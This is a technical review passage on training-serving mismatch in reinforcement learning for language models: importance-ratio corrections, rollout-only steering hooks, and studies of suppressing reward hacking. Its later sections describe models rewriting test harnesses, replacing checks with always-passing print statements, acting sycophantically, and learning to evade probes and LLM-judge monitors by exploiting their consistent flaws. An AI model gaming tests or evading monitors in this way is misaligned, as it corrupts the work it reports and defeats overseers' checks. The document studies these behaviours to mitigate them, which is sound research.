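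## Training–serving mismatch and steering in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer chooses only whether steering is on during the update computation. Reinforcement learning adds another choice, because the model first writes rollouts and the training program then runs the model over them again to compute the update. Steering can therefore be on for the first step but not the second. Engineers have encountered a simpler version of this mismatch in deployed systems, where a model trains on one kind of input and receives another in use.

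### Skew in deployed systems

Martin Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, defines training–serving skew as a difference between a model's performance in training and in serving (use by real users). Skew can arise when separate programs prepare the training and serving data, when the data change between training and serving, or when the model influences the data it later trains on.

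*TFX*, a Google paper, describes a skew of this kind in the model that ranks apps in the Google Play store. Using the software the paper presents, engineers compared the store's logs with the same day's training data and found a few input variables that were always present in training but always missing from the logs. In an online experiment, removing the difference raised the rate of app installs on the store's main page by 2%. The case resembles training-only steering because the weights had adapted to something that was later absent.

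Skew can reduce performance by much more than 2%. *ItemSuggest* (Tata, Panait et al., 2019) describes Quick Access, which suggests files that a Google Drive user is likely to open. The training examples included all of a user's activity up to the moment of the request. When the model was in use, the last few minutes were often missing because activity logged around the world took time to arrive. The service that supplied the live data also transformed them in ways that the training data didn't reflect. The model had outperformed a simple rule in offline tests, but together these differences wiped out nearly all of that advantage.

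*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) gives an example that amounts to compensation. If an input has always been miscalibrated, the model has probably adapted to the error, so quietly correcting the input can make the predictions worse.

Training–serving skew is sometimes deliberate. People click more on items at the top of a list, so a ranking model can score items highly because of their position rather than their quality. Zinkevich recommends giving the model the position as an input during training, then leaving it out or setting it to one default value when the model is in use. The position accounts for the extra clicks, so the rest of the model gives them less weight. Preventative steering works in the same way, with the vector accounting for the unwanted trait. Zinkevich also recommends adding together two separate parts to make the prediction,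 only one of which depends on position. A steering vector also starts out as a separate term, but later layers mix it with everything else, which makes it harder to remove cleanly.

To avoid accidental skew, Zinkevich recommends saving the inputs the model receives in use and training on those. YouTube's home page improved significantly after its engineers did this. The guide also recommends sharing code between training and use, and running the same example through both to check that the results match exactly. Tata and colleagues built input logging into a shared server. But a new application that relies on logged inputs may have to run on a simple rule for several days before it has collected enough data to train a model.

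### Two programs with the same weights

Language models can have a similar mismatch within training. Most current reinforcement learning systems use a fast program (the generator) to write the rollouts and a different program (the trainer) to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they add numbers in different orders, at different precisions and with different low-level code. These differences change the rounding, so the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities.

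The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the difference can reach 1.0, the maximum, for a few tokens. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier seen tokens that were certain under the generator but impossible under the trainer.

Some systems also save time by letting the generator keep producing text with old weights while the trainer updates them. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) treats this lag separately from the numerical difference, because the lag grows with every update while the numerical difference stays about the same size.

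### Correcting with importance ratios

The usual formulas for reinforcement learning assume that the model that learns from the rollouts also wrote them. If a different model wrote them, some tokens appear too often and others too rarely. The importance ratio corrects for this by weighting each token by

ratio = probability in the update / probability when generated

Suppose the next token in an answer can only be A or B. The generator gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8, while the trainer gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for A and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for B. In 1,000 rollouts, the generator produces A about 200 times. With a weight of 3, these count as about 600, which is how many the trainer would have produced.

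| Correction | Weight of A | Effective count of A | Weight of B | Effective count of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 | 1 | 800 |
| Full ratio | 3 | 600 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Ratio truncated at 2 | 2 | 400 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Ratios above 2 masked | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 400 |

Truncation and masking make the correction inexact, but they keep a few rare tokens from dominating the update. The danger is greatest when the correction covers a whole answer, because the answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. In practice, some ratios are below 1 and partly offset the others.

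Large weights also make the data less informative. Swift's *Training Inference Mismatch*, the documentation of a training library, measures this with the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / average of (w / average w)²

where w is the weight. In the example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2, so the ESS is 0.5. The 1,000 weighted rollouts are worth about 500 ordinary ones.

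### Collapse and repair

An uncorrected mismatch can ruin a training run. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several repairs on 1,460 problems from a mathematics dataset. Before training, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved each of these problems in 20–80% of 40 attempts. A sound training method should bring accuracy on them close to 100%.

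They compared two ways of storing numbers in 16 bits. BF16, the usual choice, covers a huge range but is coarse, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008. FP16 covers a smaller range more finely, and its next number after 1 is about 1.001. Where the table gives two accuracies, they come from two different training frameworks:

| Format | Correction | Peak training accuracy (%) | Outcome |
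|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | None | 73 and 84 | Collapsed |
| BF16 | Truncated ratio for each token | 82 and 88 | Collapsed later |
| BF16 | Masked ratio for the whole answer | 95 | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | Several, with similar results | 99 | Stable |

Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew before the collapse, so it could serve as an early warning. Swift's library can log the mismatch without correcting it. Zinkevich recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed systems.

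Qi and colleagues also point out that importance ratios can't remove what they call the deployment gap. The ratios correct the update, but training still fits the weights to the trainer's probabilities. The finished model usually runs on the generator's software. On a mathematics competition, the best corrected BF16 model scored 34% and the FP16 model scored 39%. Reducing the mismatch at its source, as FP16 does, resembles sharing code between training and use. *QaRL* (2026) similarly uses quantization-aware training to align the trainer with a generator that runs at low precision.

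The best correction depends on the cause of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on number puzzles, with a generator that either used low precision or never received the updated weights. Besides truncated ratios, they tested score centering, which subtracts the part of the update that would remain even if every token led to the same reward. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training without a mismatch:

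| Correction | Accuracy with a low-precision generator (%) | Accuracy with an outdated generator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

*Beyond Precision* (2026) found that corrections using truncated and masked ratios sometimes only delayed the collapse, and it proposes changing the learning rate during training instead.

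### A hook that is on only in rollouts

Adding a steering hook only to the generator deliberately creates the same kind of mismatch. The weights are identical, but the steered generator and the unsteered trainer give different probabilities. *Rollout Correction*, from the documentation of verl, another training library, says its methods can help whenever the distribution that produced the data differs from the one in training, which would include this case. But the correction may remove the effect the developer wanted from steering.

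Suppose a model can cheat on a programming task, for example by rewriting the tests that check its answer. It cheats 60% of the time without steering, and a steering hook lowers this to 20% in the rollouts. These are the same probabilities as token A's, so a cheating rollout has a ratio of 3 and an honest one has a ratio of 0.5. The problems are so hard that honest attempts always fail, so cheating earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.

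The average reward in steered rollouts is 0.2, so a cheating rollout has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.8, and an honest one has −0.2. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. Measured against the unsteered model's log-odds of cheating, this gradient is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for a cheating rollout and −0.6 for an honest one. The average push towards cheating is therefore

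0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × (−0.6) = 0.16

The same calculation gives the other cases:

| Hook in rollouts | Correction | Push towards cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None needed | 0.24 |
| On | None | 0.16 |
| On | Ratio truncated at 2 | 0.18 |
| On | Full ratio | 0.24 |

Correcting with the full ratio restores exactly the update that training would have made without the hook. A developer who adds a steering hook to a system that already corrects for rounding could therefore cancel much of the hook's effect without noticing.

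Without a correction, the hook weakens the push towards cheating by a third but doesn't reverse it. Cheating still gets more reward than honesty in the rollouts, so the weights keep moving towards it. In this example the hook divides the odds of cheating by six, so by the time the model cheats in 90% of steered rollouts, it would cheat in 98% with the hook removed. The weights have again compensated for the hook, even though it is never on during the update.

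If the hook prevented all cheating in the rollouts, training would have no cheating to reward. The model's tendency to cheat would not change, so it would still cheat 60% of the time once the developer removed the hook. Ablation in the toy model had the same result.

A strong hook also makes correction by importance sampling unreliable. In Li and colleagues' experiments with an outdated generator, importance sampling stopped working on Qwen3-1.7B when the effective sample size fell below one half. The hook in the example lowers the effective sample size to exactly one half, but only at the token where the model decides whether to cheat. Most other tokens in a real answer would be less affected.

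### Rewarding the steered rollouts

In this example, the model doesn't learn to behave as if steered, because every rollout has the same hook and the reward doesn't depend on it. Li and colleagues derive the general rule that an uncorrected update moves the trainer's probabilities towards the generator's wherever the expected advantage is positive, and away from them wherever it is negative. To make the model behave as if steered without the vector, the developer has to give the steered rollouts higher rewards than others in the same group.

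In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steer the rollouts for each question at different strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each rollout receives its usual reward for correctness plus a bonus proportional to its steering strength. They then update the unsteered model.

Suppose the unsteered model shows a behaviour in 50% of rollouts, steering towards it raises this to 70%, and steering away lowers it to 30%. If half of the rollouts go each way, with advantages of +1 and −1, the push towards the behaviour is

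½ × (0.7 − 0.5) − ½ × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.2

A full importance ratio would reduce this to zero, because the bonus depends on the strength of the steering, not on the rollout's contents. The method avoids the problem because its ratio compares the unsteered model before and after an update, so the steering hook doesn't affect the ratio.

Zhang and colleagues tested four behaviours, including verbosity and the level of expertise in an explanation, on mathematics and general knowledge questions. They report better control of the behaviour than with only a reward for it, and equal or better accuracy. They also warn that the mismatch could become harmful if the steered rollouts differ too much from the unsteered model's.

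*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) also steers only the rollouts, but does so to make the model try a wider range of solutions. It gives each rollout one of several vectors or none, and limits the mismatch with a bounded importance weight. That choice fits the purpose, since the model is supposed to learn from the successful solutions rather than absorb the vectors.

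### Help that disappears after training

Developers can help a model during rollouts with hints as well as vectors. When a problem is so hard that every rollout fails, the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. One remedy is to put the first half of a correct solution in the prompt as a hint. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, tested two models trained this way on their training problems, with and without the hint, and measured the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Removing the hint lowered that chance by 27 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 11 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

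They conclude that the models had come to rely on the hint. But half a solution makes a problem easier for any model, so some drop would have occurred even if the models had not come to rely on it. Comparing them with the untrained models, with and without hints, would show how much training added to the drop.

The proposed remedy is to replace the hint with a vector that stays on when the model is in use. At each training step, the model writes rollouts with and without the hint. The program first adjusts the vector so that adding it, without the hint in the prompt, makes the hinted rollouts more likely relative to the others. It then updates the weights with the vector off. At the last step, it updates only the vector, so that the vector fits the final weights. With the vector on, the two models improved by an average of 2.6 and 2.2 points across the math and science tests.

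This is post-hoc steering with a vector that never goes out of date.

### Suppressing reward hacking in rollouts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) compared a hook in the rollouts with penalties in the reward. They trained Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it.

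Without any intervention, both models went through three phases. For about ten steps they often rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each update made this last phase begin sooner. On easier problems, Llama still reached the last phase but Phi never did. Cheating therefore depended partly on how much reward honest work could earn, as in the example where honest attempts always fail.

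The researchers computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, a support worker either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The direction separated cheating rollouts from others with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51–0.57 for directions such as formality.

They used the direction in two ways. Rollout-time suppression removed the positive part of each activation along it while the model wrote, which is the same as capping at zero. The two direction penalties left the rollouts alone and lowered the reward of any rollout with an above-average score along the direction. Another penalty relied on Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of whether the rollout was exploiting the tests. After 200 steps, the researchers measured how often each model cheated when it could, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't:

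| Intervention in training | Phi: cheated (%) | Phi: solved (%) | Llama: cheated (%) | Llama: solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Rollout-time suppression | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Judge's penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Direction penalty, subtracted | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Direction penalty, multiplied | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

Models that had trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% (Phi) and 6.8% (Llama), so even the best penalty didn't recover all of the lost ability. The multiplied penalty also reduced cheating in two Qwen3 models, from 79% to 18% and from 75% to 16%. The researchers didn't test suppression on those models.

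### Testing the explanation

Wu and Tang explain that suppression did worse because it acts only while the model generates text, so training can still change the weights to get around the blocked direction. They explain the judge's penalty the same way, but that penalty lowers the reward, so it is part of the training signal, as the direction penalties are. The judge's penalty also worked much better than the subtracted direction penalty, which was only slightly better than suppression. So being part of the training signal can't be what distinguishes the successful methods from the others.

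The size of the penalties explains more. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, while an honest attempt that ran but failed earned 0.5. If z is how far a rollout's direction score lies above the group's average, in standard deviations, the subtracted penalty leaves 3.5 − 2z. The multiplied penalty leaves 3.5 × (1 − ασ(z)), where σ is the logistic function and the main experiments used α = 2. These are the rewards that remain for a successful cheat:

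| Score above average (z) | Subtracted | Multiplied, α = 1 | Multiplied, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −2.7 |

Under the subtracted penalty, a typical cheat still earns more than an honest failure. With α = 2, the multiplied penalty makes the reward negative for every cheat with an above-average score. Phi's results fit this pattern, since the multiplied penalty left cheating at 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

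The paper's account of how it computes the direction score can't be right as written. It describes the score as coming from the last token of the prompt, but all 16 rollouts in a group share a prompt, so their scores would be identical and the penalty would be zero. The scores presumably came from the answers.

The model may still have learned to cheat without using the blocked direction, but the results don't show this. Because the hook was off during the update, training could also have strengthened cheating along that direction. Whenever a steered rollout cheated successfully, the update made cheating more likely in the unsteered model, where the direction was still available. Testing the finished model with the hook on and off would distinguish the two explanations. If the hook still prevented most of the cheating, the model hadn't learned to cheat without the blocked direction.

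Wu and Tang also recomputed the direction after reinforcement learning, and its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. Ordinary training therefore barely moved the direction, whether or not the model learned to cheat. But they compared only models trained without an intervention, so the result does not show whether suppression made the model use other directions. The backtracking experiment described earlier also showed that a direction can stay in place while the rest of the network changes its response to it.

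The experiment also leaves out a hook that is on in both the rollouts and the update. The studies discussed so far cover only some of the combinations:

| Rollouts | Update | Use | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | Wu and Tang's suppression, Zhang and colleagues |
| Off | Off | On | Ustaomeroglu and Qu's steering, Le and colleagues |
| On | On | Off | None |
| On | On | On | None |

For additive steering, turning the hook on during the update might change little. In the cheating example, if the hook simply shifts the log-odds, the push is 0.16 with or without it. The hook should matter more for ablation, because the gradient along the blocked direction is zero. Training couldn't strengthen the direction through that gradient, so the main way left to earn the reward would be to route around it.

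### A benchmark of penalties and prompts

A benchmark released in December 2025 allows a closer look at penalties. The original version trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a similar loophole. The model almost never cheated before training, but it found the loophole within 80–100 steps and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a later version, which adds a medical chatbot that earns part of its reward for sycophancy.

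Researchers tested two ways to use a monitor that flags cheating. Penalties lower the reward of flagged rollouts, while screening leaves those rollouts out of the update. The researchers ran each version three times. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained either way solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because it removes the reward for cheating but doesn't penalize it. Attempts to overwrite the tests continued to spread among answers that were also correct.

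A monitor's overall accuracy did not reliably predict how well penalties based on it prevented cheating. A linear probe that was only 80% accurate during training kept cheating at 0% when used for penalties. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate and made random errors, cheating averaged 15% because the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect early signs of cheating. The type of error could also explain the difference, since accuracy counts both false alarms and missed cheating, but only missed cheating is rewarded. An LLM judge with about 50% accuracy still gave some protection when used for penalties because it caught 85–95% of the cheating, but its false alarms reduced how much the model learned.

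The rewards show how much a few missed cheats matter. A cheat that the monitor missed earned 3.5 points, and one that it caught earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure. If the monitor misses a share m of the cheats, cheating earns on average

0.5(1 − m) + 3.5m = 0.5 + 3m

This is more than an honest failure earns unless m is zero. Raising the penalty by one point would change the average to −0.5 + 4m, so cheating would earn more than an honest failure only if the monitor missed more than a quarter of the cheating. But a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags honest work.

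Inoculation prompting gave inconsistent protection. Some runs ended with little cheating, while others learned it almost completely, and the most protective prompt also reduced problem-solving the most. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training text. The researchers chose prompts that made the original model cheat more, so the rollouts contained more successful cheats for training to reward. Preventative steering would have the same problem if the hook were on during rollouts. These results don't conflict with the success of inoculation prompting in production training, where the aim was to keep cheating from turning into broader misalignment.

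The variation between runs is also a reason for caution about Wu and Tang's results, which give a single figure for each method. In the benchmark, most runs either avoided cheating or ended with a cheating rate of 40–60%, so one more run could change an average a lot.

### Training against a probe

When a probe's output affects the reward, the model can raise its reward by changing what the probe detects. In the benchmark runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, while in the other runs it changed little. In one run with a judge, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. In a run with a probe, the model wrote more comments in its code, including misleading ones. The runs were too few to show that these changes caused the monitors to fail.

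*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives stronger evidence. It trained its main probes on data from outside the environment and didn't tell its judges about the specific loophole, a realistic setup for a developer who hasn't found it yet. Models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting consistent flaws in them. Monitors that gave the model more information during training suppressed cheating better, but models also evaded them more often.

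This evasion is less direct than in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, where the monitor's score was part of the loss. A penalty on the reward provides no gradient for lowering the score. The model first has to write an answer that the monitor happens to miss, and training then makes similar answers more likely. The model can therefore learn to evade a monitor that consistently misses some kinds of answers, but not one whose errors are random, because then no kind of answer is missed more often than another.

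The same paper found that adding easier problems can reduce cheating, which agrees with Phi's results. With better monitors, the rate of reward hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% in two other settings, a medical chatbot that could earn reward through sycophancy and a biography writer that could earn it by inventing facts.
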